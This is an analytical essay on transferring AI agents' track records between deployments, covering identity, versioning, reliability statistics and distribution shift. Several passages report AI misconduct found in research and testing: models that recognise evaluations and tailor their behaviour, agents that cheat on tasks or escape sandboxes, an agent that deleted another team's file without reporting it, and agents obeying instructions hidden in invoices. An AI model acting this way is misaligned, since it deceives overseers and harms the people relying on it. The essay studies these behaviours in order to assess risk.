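# Should an AI agent's track record in one deployment count in another?

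## What a track record is and what it means to transfer it

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools, memory and permissions that let it act, for example by searching a mailbox, updating a ledger or sending a payment. Companies increasingly give agents work that clerks used to do, and a vendor whose agent has done well at one company will want to place it at another. The second company must then decide how much to rely on the first company's experience. Employers make a similar judgement when they read references, as do aviation regulators when a manufacturer wants to reuse software that has already flown in another role.

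Suppose an agent at company A has processed 3,000 supplier invoices with no serious error. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and queues it for payment, and a member of A's staff then releases the money. Company B is considering the same agent but wants it to approve payments itself. How much should the 3,000 invoices count in B's decision?

A *deployment* is one agent at work in one organisation, with particular tasks, permissions and supervision. The job at A, where the agent earned its record, is the *home deployment*, and the job at B is the *receiving deployment*. The agent's *track record* is the logged outcomes of its past tasks, good and bad, including the small errors that the phrase "no serious error" leaves out. A *reputation* is a summary of track records that others can read, often a score. B will probably see only a summary, not A's log. That summary needs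 an *issuer*, a party that signs or vouches for a claim about the agent. The issuer could be A, a marketplace that lists the agent, or the vendor, which earns money if B says yes. B is the *relying party*, which acts on the claim and bears the loss if the claim is wrong.

### Identity, permission and conduct

The word "verified" on a sales page can refer to who an agent is, what it may do, or how it has behaved, and each claim needs its own evidence. A cryptographic key can prove that the program asking for access to B's ledger is the one the vendor operates under that name. A permission list can show that A allowed the program to read invoices and queue payments, and forbade it to change a supplier's bank details. Only the log of the 3,000 invoices is evidence of how the agent behaved with those permissions. Even a clean log gives the agent no authority at B, because only B can grant access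 to B's money.

Most existing systems deal with identity and permission. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* that public key infrastructure, the system of keys and certificates behind secure websites, establishes who operates a service but not how well the service performs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is planning a project on agent identity. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), divides the problem into identification, authentication (proof of a claimed identity), authorisation and logging. Good logs would supply the raw material for a track record, but the paper's questions do not cover how to judge the conduct recorded in them. The project also leaves external agents from untrusted sources, a case close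 to B's, for a possible later phase.

Reputation also differs from trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that whoever delegates a task sets for that task. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes job. Given the same 3,000 entries, B might accept the agent for sorting invoices into folders but refuse it for approving a large payment. These decisions are consistent because the threshold depends on what B stands to lose, even if the agent's score carries over from another company.

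B's trust would also have a different basis from A's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes trust based on direct knowledge, trust based on a third party's vouching, and trust built by watching behaviour over many interactions. A watched the agent work, whereas B has only someone's account of what A saw.

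### Five conditions

A's record would be good evidence for B if five things held:

1. B would run the same agent. A vendor can swap the model or rewrite the instructions and keep the name, in which case A's log describes something else.
2. The tasks are comparable. If A buys from a few regular suppliers and B from hundreds of new ones, the log covers little of what the agent would meet at B.
3. The stakes are comparable, meaning that a failure at B would cost about as much as a failure at A.
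4. The agent behaves alike in both settings, including when one company checks its work closely and the other does not.
5. The issuer's report is true, and it is still current.

The invoice case falls short on two of them. The agent at A never approved a payment, and its mistakes there did little harm because a person had to approve each payment before it reached the bank. A longer log of thirty thousand queued invoices would give B a better estimate of how often the agent misreads an invoice, but B would know no more than before about what the agent does when it can make payments itself.

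Aviation engineers had a similar list well before anyone sold AI agents. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) wrote the *Software Service History Handbook* for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It sets out when software's past service can count towards certifying it for a new use. An assessor has to establish that the manufacturer controlled the software's versions, that somebody reliably recorded its failures, and that the old operation and computing environment resemble the new ones. Ferrell and Ferrell urge caution when the earlier use was less critical. They call the idea simple in theory but say that in practice it "has proved extremely problematic".

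One of their cautionary cases is the Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Engineers had designed the system to run for hours at a time against aircraft. Its operators ran it for days against missiles, and an uncorrected drift in its clock grew until the system failed. The software had met its specification, and the drift became a fault only when the job changed. Another example in the handbook applies better to invoices. If a software function runs only during landing, total flight hours are a poor measure of its service. Likewise, the relevant count for B is the number of payments the agent has released unaided, which is zero.

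Researchers studying AI agents have made the same point about tasks. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine choosing an agent for a security audit of a contract that protects $10 million in assets. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, checked by automated tests. The other has a much shorter history, but it includes 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, checked by human experts. A single pooled score would probably favour the debugger. Chishti and colleagues would ignore its debugging history altogether for this job. They seem right to give that history less weight, but ignoring it may be too strict, because the two skills surely overlap somewhat.

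The fourth condition has no close counterpart in the aviation list. Certifiers of avionics had little reason to worry that a flight computer would detect an inspection and perform better during it. That worry has some basis with AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were under evaluation, or tailored their performance to it. If B supervises less than A did, a record earned under A's close supervision could mislead B even when every entry is accurate.

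### The case for letting records travel

B could ignore A's record altogether. If every company did that, an agent would start with no record at each new company, and each company would pay to repeat tests that earlier ones had already paid for. Chard and colleagues make a similar argument about the tools and data services that agents depend on. Each agent now has to relearn which of them are unreliable, which hurts both the agent and the wider community. They are more cautious about records of an agent's own work, which may be specific to the task and transfer poorly. An agent that several companies hire falls between these two cases, because it is a shared resource, like a payment service, but its performance depends heavily on what each company asks it to do.

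Newcomers are hurt most, because an agent without a track record has trouble getting one. Under *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating agents in marketplaces from their payment histories, a newly listed provider stays unrated until at least one connected buyer adopts it, and buyers have reason to hesitate over an unrated provider. The best evidence that this "cold start" wastes ability comes from human workers. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly selected workers through an online marketplace and gave them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and so did receiving a more detailed evaluation. Under plausible assumptions, the market gained more than the experiment cost, which suggests that some of these workers had been idle even though they were worth hiring.

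Her explanation is that an employer who tries out a novice pays to produce information that, once public, benefits the novice. Employers therefore try out too few novices. B is in the same position with an untried agent, except that a vendor can offer the first month free, which a novice worker often cannot afford to do. The experiment also took place inside a single marketplace, so it supports making records public more directly than transferring them between settings.

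Some evidence suggests that newcomers can get work without a track record, even if nobody intervenes to help them. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI systems chose the carriers, and new carriers still got work because other carriers turned down loads and the shippers had to look elsewhere. This depends on the established carriers being full or unwilling. It may happen less often among software agents, since a vendor with a popular agent can usually run more copies of it.

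Whoever holds the records also gains power over those who need them. Corten, Kas and colleagues (2023), in *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*, observe that gig workers typically cannot take their ratings from one platform to another, and that rebuilding a reputation can be prohibitively expensive. Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn (2025), in *Lock-In Effects in Online Labor Markets*, write that platforms can exploit this, for example by charging higher fees. In their online experiment, platforms were better able to profit from lock-in when ratings could not move, while portable ratings made workers more mobile and raised the wages of the highly rated ones. An agent vendor whose entire history sits in one marketplace's database is in the same weak position in a dispute over fees, and so is a company that wants to move an agent it likes to a cheaper host.

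In March 2015, one of the two dominant online markets for illegal drugs suddenly shut, and *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) follows the sellers who had to move to the other. Their reputations did not fully transfer, even though many were presumably the same people selling the same goods to similar buyers, so several of the five conditions held about as well as they ever do. Agents already face a similar problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) finds that under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent registration and feedback, scores from one chain do not carry over to another.

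Bad records matter at least as much as good ones. Suppose a third company, C, had caught the invoice agent paying a fraudulent supplier and stopped using it. By default, B would never find out. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation's logs and monitoring stay separate from everyone else's unless somebody arranges to connect them. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent, or whoever controls it, can exploit a good reputation for one profitable betrayal and then re-enter the market under a new identity, though it would not need a new identity where companies share no information.

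### Full transfer, no transfer and partial credit

Under full transfer, B would treat the 3,000 invoices as if B had watched the agent process them, and would give the agent as much freedom as that experience would justify. This policy is sound only when all five conditions hold, and here two of them clearly fail.

No transfer means that B starts with no record of the agent. This looks cautious and may well be the right policy for approving large payments, but it discards warnings as well as praise. Chard and colleagues require any reputation system to distinguish an agent nobody has rated from an average one. A company that accepts no outside records can't do that on the day an agent arrives, because it can't tell apart an agent with 3,000 clean invoices, one that its vendor released yesterday and one that C dismissed.

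With partial credit, B relies on the record for some decisions but not others. B might shorten the supervised trial and skip testing whether the agent can read an invoice, but still have a person approve payments until the agent has a history at B. B could then widen the agent's access in steps, which Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority. For aircraft software, Ferrell and Ferrell similarly recommend finding out which features were never exercised in past service and verifying those separately.

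Aviation standards allow credit of this kind. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) explain in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* that a manufacturer with an acceptable justification may use service history to satisfy part of a safety objective. They turned the existing guidance into step-by-step decision diagrams, and most paths ended with the assessor discarding the history. One reason was that the method needed detailed data that the original operators might never have collected. B could have the same problem. It would have little to give credit for if A logged only whether each invoice went through, and not the invoice's size, which version of the agent handled it or whether a clerk stepped in.

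## Which part of an agent the record belongs to

A's record counts for B only if B would run the same agent, and each part of an agent can change separately. An agent consists of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its responses), the system instructions (standing text that the model receives before every task), the tools, the memory and the permissions. Its results also depend on two parts of the deployment, the staff who supervise the agent and the operator (the company that runs and maintains it). A's log recorded what all seven produced together, so we can't tell from 3,000 clean invoices which of them was responsible.

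### What each change does to the invoice record

The vendor of the invoice agent probably rents its model from a large AI company. If the vendor switches to a newer model, the agent keeps its name and login, and A's clerks may not notice. Suppose the switch happened after invoice 2,400. A's log then holds two records, one of 2,400 invoices processed by a model that B will never use and one of 600 processed by the model B would get. If nobody wrote down the date of the switch, B can't separate them.

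Instructions probably change more often than models do, because every customer has its own approval rules. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models through 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and counted how often they cheated. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given an instruction against cheating. So an instruction that kept the agent from cheating at A might have no effect, or make it cheat more, once the vendor changes the model.

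A new payment tool leaves the agent's skill at reading invoices roughly unchanged, but lets it do something that A's log never covered. The tool can also change how the agent handles old problems. When an invoice and a purchase order differed by a few euros, the agent at A could only flag the mismatch. With a payment tool, it could pay the lower amount without flagging the mismatch.

Permissions raise a similar difficulty. The agent never altered a supplier's bank details at A, but A had forbidden it to, so B can't give it much credit for restraint. Permissions also don't fully determine what an agent does. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that extend its access.

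Whether the agent keeps its memory affects which part of A's log is most relevant to B. After processing many invoices at A, the agent may have stored notes on which suppliers write the day before the month and which tend to send the same bill twice. A would probably insist that the vendor wipe those notes before taking the agent elsewhere, since they describe A's business. B would then get the agent as it was on its first day, so the first few hundred entries in A's log would be a better guide to its performance at B than the last few hundred. If the vendor keeps the notes instead, the agent brings habits from A to B, perhaps including not double-checking one supplier's invoices.

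Changing the human reviewer changes the log as well as the work. When a careful clerk sends doubtful matches back, the agent's errors enter the log as corrections, but if a hurried clerk approves those matches, the errors may never appear. NIST describes how frequent approval requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. If recorded errors fell after A changed its reviewer, the agent may have improved, or the new reviewer may be checking less carefully.

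Even if a new operator changes nothing on the first day, it will decide when to update the model, who may edit the instructions and how fast to react when something breaks. A's good results partly reflect how its operator made those decisions. If the vendor ran the agent for A but B plans to run it on its own servers, B takes over that work with no experience of it.

### Why a key or a name can stay the same

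A cryptographic key proves that whoever sent a request holds the key. The key isn't tied to particular weights or instructions, so the vendor can replace every part of the agent and keep signing with the same key. As NIST points out, the fixed keys that many agents carry don't even prove the sender's identity, because any person or program that obtains one can use it.

Product names can also obscure which model did the work. The AI company Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A single name can also cover more than one model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics.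 This affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and an invoice would rarely trigger it, though Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. A log that named only "Fable 5" would not show which of the two models had responded.

A vendor could narrow this gap by signing a fingerprint of the agent's configuration. This is a short code computed from the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and it changes whenever any of them does. But B would learn only that something had changed, since a corrected spelling mistake and a new payment tool would each produce a new code. A vendor that rents its model also can't inspect the weights, so it would depend on the AI company to announce any change to the model.

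Current work on agent identity mostly has another purpose. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. That helps B find out who is answerable for a bad payment, but not which version of the agent made the earlier good ones. NIST also notes that companies commonly deploy short-lived agents, and wants their credentials to be equally short-lived. If the vendor starts a fresh copy of the agent for every invoice, each copy's record would have only one entry. The record has to belong to something that lasts longer, such as the configuration or the operator.

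Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a related confusion among the engineers who write internet standards, who have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. The distinction is harder to avoid when an agent creates a subagent for part of a task. In her view, what a service needs to know about an agent depends on what the information is for. Assigning liability, blocking malicious requests and serving an agent efficiently may each require different information, and sometimes no identification at all. Judging a track record is another purpose, and it requires details of the agent's configuration that the others may not.

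Flanagan also worries that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services link one person's activities. Companies have a similar worry, because a log detailed enough to satisfy B might reveal who supplies A and at what prices. That gives A a reason to disclose less than B needs.

### How much versions differ

A silent update matters to B because some new versions behave differently from old ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos became less prone to escape from a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) in the company's controlled tests with version 5.2, released in November 2026.

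The improvement may partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested. In a separate Anthropic audit, Mythos 5.2 showed signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

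B also can't assume that updates always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their standard safety evaluation results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. That version came out in September, between the June and November releases, so six months of invoices could span three versions of one product.

Models from one maker can differ widely, so a reference stating only that an agent "runs on Gemini" would be almost useless. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes the rate at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation, in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent that had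 to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Flash is Google's line of lighter, faster models, so the gap between Flash and Neon isn't purely the effect of an update.

Other versions hardly differ. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Three of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated at rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. With 475 runs per model, differences that small could be chance. The institute attributes cheating largely to a company's training techniques, and not just to a model's ability. A vendor's assurance that a new version is at least as capable as the old one therefore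 doesn't establish how the new version will behave.

These tests show that B can't judge the size of a change from the version number. None of them involved invoices, though, and the percentages can't be converted into payment errors.

### Pooling records by model

An AI company may sell access to one model to thousands of vendors and customers, whose agents all run on identical weights. For some questions, it is sound to combine these agents' records. If the model sometimes misreads handwritten totals, each company may see two or three cases and ignore them, but the pattern would be visible in the combined logs of 200 companies.

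But a pooled rate hides differences in everything other than the weights. Suppose nine-tenths of the pooled invoices come from agents that only queue payments and make serious errors 0.1% of the time. The remaining tenth come from agents that release payments themselves and make serious errors 3% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.39%, which overstates the risk about fourfold for a company that wants an agent to queue payments and understates it nearly eightfold for B. Kouremetis's results suggest that such gaps are plausible, since different instructions alone changed the average cheating rate in his exercises almost fourfold.

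Agents that share weights also share flaws. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day and fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and B would almost never see a hundred fail at once. If they instead share one flaw, which an unusual invoice format triggers one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but nothing happens for long stretches and then all 1,000 fail together. A thousand clean logs from one of those stretches are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about that flaw than to a thousand. B would also gain less than it might expect from having a second agent check the first if both ran on the same model.

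Pooling records by model is legitimate if each record includes the agent's configuration, and it works better for warnings than for praise. If C found that its agent obeyed instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice, every company using the same model would have reason to check its own agent. Those companies would learn much less from C's praise for an agent that only sorted invoices.

### Identities that can be sold

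A record can also pass to someone who had no part in earning it. Under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering agents, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains that clients' feedback attaches to the agent's number, so it stays with the token after a sale, although the registry clears the old payment address. The owner can also point the token to a new registration file, the document that lists what the agent does and where to reach it. A buyer could therefore acquire months of praise for matching invoices, attach it to a different program and offer that program to B the same day.

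Some sales are harmless. A company that buys the vendor's whole business, including its engineers and software, may run exactly the same agent. An owner who can sell a name also has a reason to keep its record clean until the sale. But a good name may be worth most to a buyer who could not earn one. Transfers of these tokens are public, so B could look up the date and disregard earlier feedback. If a buyer instead acquires the company that owns the token, or simply its private key, no transfer is recorded.

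### Which changes should void a record

New model weights should void A's record until somebody has tested the new model. A sale of the agent's identity should also void the record, unless the buyer can show that the configuration is unchanged. B should be just as strict with a log that doesn't identify the agent's version, because B can't rule out that everything has changed.

A voided record can still be used to test the new version. A could run that version on its 3,000 invoices with known outcomes, without showing B any supplier's data. A good result would restore much of the credit for reading and matching, but less of the credit for good conduct, because no real money moves in a replay and the agent might recognise it as a test.

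Several other changes should only reduce how much the record counts. If the agent gets a new payment tool or a wider permission, B can keep the credit for reading invoices and start the count of payments at zero. After a memory wipe, B should rely on the early entries. B should also discount the record if the reviewer or operator is new, though there is little evidence on how much. Edited instructions are harder to classify. Given Kouremetis's results, it seems wise to treat any edit to the rules on checks and approvals as a large change until a test shows otherwise.

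B can ignore a routine key change by the same operator, a new product name, a move to other servers or an extra copy of the same configuration. Removing a permission the agent never used is probably harmless too.

Bad entries should stay on the record through all these changes. If an update erased failures along with successes, the vendor could remove C's complaint about the fraudulent supplier by installing an update. This would be whitewashing, even though the agent kept its name. The complaint should stay with the vendor and the model until someone shows that the flaw is gone, for instance by testing the new version on the same kind of fraudulent invoice.

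## What a clean record shows, and what changes when the tasks change

Suppose A and B run the same version of the invoice agent, and B only wants it to queue payments, as it did at A. Even then, 3,000 clean invoices don't show that the agent never fails. An agent that makes one serious error per 10,000 invoices would get through 3,000 without one about three times in four.

### How low the failure rate must be

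Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one invoice. Assume for now that the invoices are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n clean invoices in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of 3,000 clean invoices would be less than one in a trillion, so B can rule out a failure rate that high. Lower values of p make the clean log less surprising. By convention, statisticians stop at the value of p that would give a clean log only 5% of the time:

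(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. For A's 3,000 invoices, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1%.

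Saying that p has a 95% chance of being below 0.1% requires a *prior*, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed before anyone saw the log, and the bound doesn't include one. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean invoices, the updated belief about p follows a Beta(1, n + 1) distribution, whose mean is 1/(n + 2). For A's log, the mean is 1/3,002, or about 0.033%. The 95th percentile of this distribution is almost equal to the rule-of-three bound. Under the same prior, the chance that the next 3,000 invoices will also be clean is 3,001/6,001, or about even.

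With no failures in the data, the prior strongly influences the answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance, and finds that they give quite different results. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, would lower the upper limit for A's log from 0.10% to about 0.064% and halve the mean. The paper recommends a prior that reflects what is known. In its main example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But the older agent had a known risk of 0.15%, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. B could similarly start from the failure rates of other invoice agents, if it can find them. It should choose the prior itself, since a vendor could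 pick a flattering one.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% when the rule-of-three bound was used as the test's false-positive rate, and at 5.3% when the mean was used, based on a prior that drew on medical advice. The bound looked cautious but made the disorder seem less likely. If B wants to compare the agent's expected errors with those of its clerks, it should use the mean for both. The upper bound is useful for finding out how bad the agent could be while still being consistent with the log.

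### When 0.1% is too low

The rule of three assumes that each invoice is an independent test. Suppose A has 100 suppliers, each sending 30 invoices in one unchanging format, and the agent reads a given format either always correctly or always incorrectly. A's 3,000 invoices then count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Most real logs would fall between these extremes, because amounts and dates vary even when the format doesn't. Reliability engineers have the same problem with conventional software, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends their methods to correlated tests.

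Unnoticed errors also weaken the bound. If A's clerks catch only a quarter of serious errors, the clean log limits the rate of *noticed* errors to 0.1%, but the full rate could be as high as 0.4%. Some errors also take time to appear. A may discover a duplicate payment only when an auditor reconciles the accounts at year-end, so last month's entries deserve less confidence than last year's.

The vendor may also choose which log B sees. Suppose the vendor has 20 customers with 3,000 invoices each, and the agent's true failure rate is 0.1% at all of them. Each customer has a 5% chance of a clean log, so on average one of the 20 will have a clean log, and the vendor can present that customer as its reference. Selection can also happen inside A, for instance if clerks remove the awkward invoices before the agent gets to them.

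A vendor that has just fixed a fault will want to restart the count. Suppose the agent failed on its 200th invoice, the vendor corrected the fault, and 3,000 clean invoices followed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume the fix made no difference, than to restart from zero. With one failure in 3,200 invoices and a uniform prior, the mean failure rate is 2/3,202, or about 0.062%, nearly twice the figure B would get from the 3,000 later invoices alone.

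### A different mix of invoices

Suppose A's log has none of these defects, but B's invoices are harder. At A, 98% of invoices were routine, and in 2% the supplier and the company disagreed about the price or the quantity. At B, 30% are disputed. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the tasks that produced the evidence and the tasks B wants to apply it to. Software engineers describe a program's workload with an *operational profile*, which *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes as dividing the possible inputs into types and giving each a probability. The agent's profiles at A and B are very different.

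The usual correction is *importance weighting*. Each case from A counts in proportion to how common its type is at B, relative to A:

weight = share at B ÷ share at A

| | Routine | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in A's log | 2,940 | 60 |
| Share at A | 98% | 2% |
| Share at B | 70% | 30% |
| Weight | 0.714 | 15 |
| Upper bound on failure rate (95%) | about 0.1% | about 5% |

To estimate the failure rate at B, we add up the weights of the failed cases and divide by 3,000. A's log contains no failed cases, so the estimate is zero, however large the weights are. The usual formula for the margin of error also gives zero, so the estimate looks perfectly precise even though it depends heavily on only 60 invoices.

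The *effective sample size* partly reflects this. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 3,000² ÷ 15,000 = 600. The reweighted log is about as informative as 600 invoices from B's own mix, a fifth of its nominal size. Applying the rule of three to 600 gives a bound of 0.5%, which is still too optimistic. The formula measures how much unequal weights add to the uncertainty of an average when outcomes are equally variable in every type, so it doesn't account for the possibility that nearly all the failures occur in the rare type.

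B can allow for that possibility by treating the types separately. Sixty clean disputed invoices are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/60, or 5%, on disputed invoices. An agent that fails on 5% of disputed invoices and never on routine ones would have an overall failure rate of 2% × 5% = 0.1% at A, and about a one-in-twenty chance of producing A's clean log. At B it would fail on 30% × 5% = 1.5% of all invoices, 15 times as often. That is the worst case for B at the same level of confidence, because no other division of failures between the two types gives a higher rate.

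The worst case, a 1.5% failure rate at B, isn't the most likely one, though. With a separate uniform prior for each type, the mean failure rate at B is about 0.5%. Both figures depend almost entirely on the disputed invoices. Sixty more clean disputed cases would halve the worst case to 0.75%, whereas 60 more routine ones would not change it. Whether a 1.5% failure rate is acceptable at B depends on what each failure costs.

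### A kind of task that A never had

Suppose that 5% of B's invoices are in foreign currencies, and A never received one. The weight for this type would be 5% divided by zero, and A's log has no cases to apply it to. Nothing in the log rules out the agent failing on every foreign invoice, which could add five percentage points to B's failure rate. Another million domestic invoices wouldn't reduce that possible increase, but sixty clean foreign invoices in a trial at B would cut it to a quarter of a point.

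B may have other reasons for optimism, such as evidence that the underlying model handles exchange rates well. It can at least see that A's log has no foreign invoices. A gap is more dangerous when it involves a feature of the work that nobody thought to record, and such a gap led to the loss of a rocket in 1996.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part of the software, which aligned the instruments before launch, kept running on Ariane 4 for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. The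 team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it to keep the software common to both rockets.

During those 40 seconds, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's path, the number stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

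No Ariane 4 flight with this system had triggered the fault, because none could have produced a large enough value. A hundred more flights would not have revealed it, and neither would weighting the old ones differently. Comparing the new flight path with the software's limits would have helped, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against it. The engineers had planned to include the real unit in simulations of the whole flight, but they dropped this in 1992, partly because they regarded the unit as already fully qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

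The board recommended that engineers identify the assumptions hidden in reused code and state every restriction on its use. Such assumptions are harder to find in an invoice agent than in a number format, because the agent's limits lie somewhere in the model's weights. B could still ask for the largest amount, the longest document and the greatest number of line items in A's log, and then look for invoices of its own that exceed them.

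### The same invoice under a different rule

Importance weighting assumes that a correct action at A would also be correct at B. Suppose a supplier bills €1,030 for an order of €1,000. A accepts differences of up to 5%, so the agent queues the invoice and the log records a success. B requires an exact match, so the same action there would be a failure. If 4% of A's invoices had small differences like this, 120 of A's successes would be failures under B's rule. Reweighting can't correct this, because it still uses the outcomes recorded under A's rule.

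If A kept each invoice together with the agent's action, B could regrade the actions under its own rule. The new grades would show how often the two companies' rules conflict, but the agent was following A's instructions when it let the €30 go. B can find out whether the agent would obey B's rule only by testing it with B's instructions.

A theorem in machine learning brings the change of mix and the change of rule together. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010, for programs that make yes-or-no decisions. We can apply it to the agent's choice between queuing an invoice and flagging it. Let h be the agent's decision rule, and let H be a class of possible rules that contains it. Then:

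ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + ½ d(A, B) + λ

The agent's error rate at B is at most its error rate at A, plus a measure of how much the two companies' invoices differ, plus a measure of how far their correct answers conflict. The middle term, ½ d(A, B), is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on A's invoices and how often they disagree on B's. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates at A and B that any single rule in H could achieve.

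In the example with two types of invoice, disputed cases make up 2% of the work at A and 30% at B. Two rules that disagree on exactly the disputed invoices therefore disagree 28 points more often at B than at A, and the theorem allows an error rate at B of more than 28%. Treating the two types separately gave 1.5%. The theorem's figure is much looser because it must hold for every rule in the class and doesn't use the agent's 60 clean disputed cases. If the companies' rules conflict on 4% of invoices at both A and B, then λ is at least 4%, because any single rule must get each of those invoices wrong at one company or the other.

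The bound is also hard to calculate for a real agent, so I would not expect anyone to approve one on the strength of it. To estimate d, B needs a sample of invoices from both companies, though not the correct answers. To estimate λ, B needs correct answers for its own invoices, and a company that had many of those could simply test the agent on them. The estimate of d also depends on the class H. A large language model can represent such a wide range of rules that some pair will separate almost any two samples of invoices, which pushes the estimate towards its maximum.

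### Credit for equipment already proven in use

Standards outside aviation, such as IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics, also give credit for past service by accepting "proven in use" arguments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors often either reuse such evidence in full or discard it, because the standards don't specify how much it should count. The paper proposes a way to calculate partial credit.

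One example is a self-driving car that has operated without failure in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Many different priors fit these two beliefs. The method uses the lowest confidence that any of these priors would support, so the assessor doesn't have to defend a particular one.

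The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the method gives at least 84.4% confidence that it does. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace roughly 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much winter driving can add.

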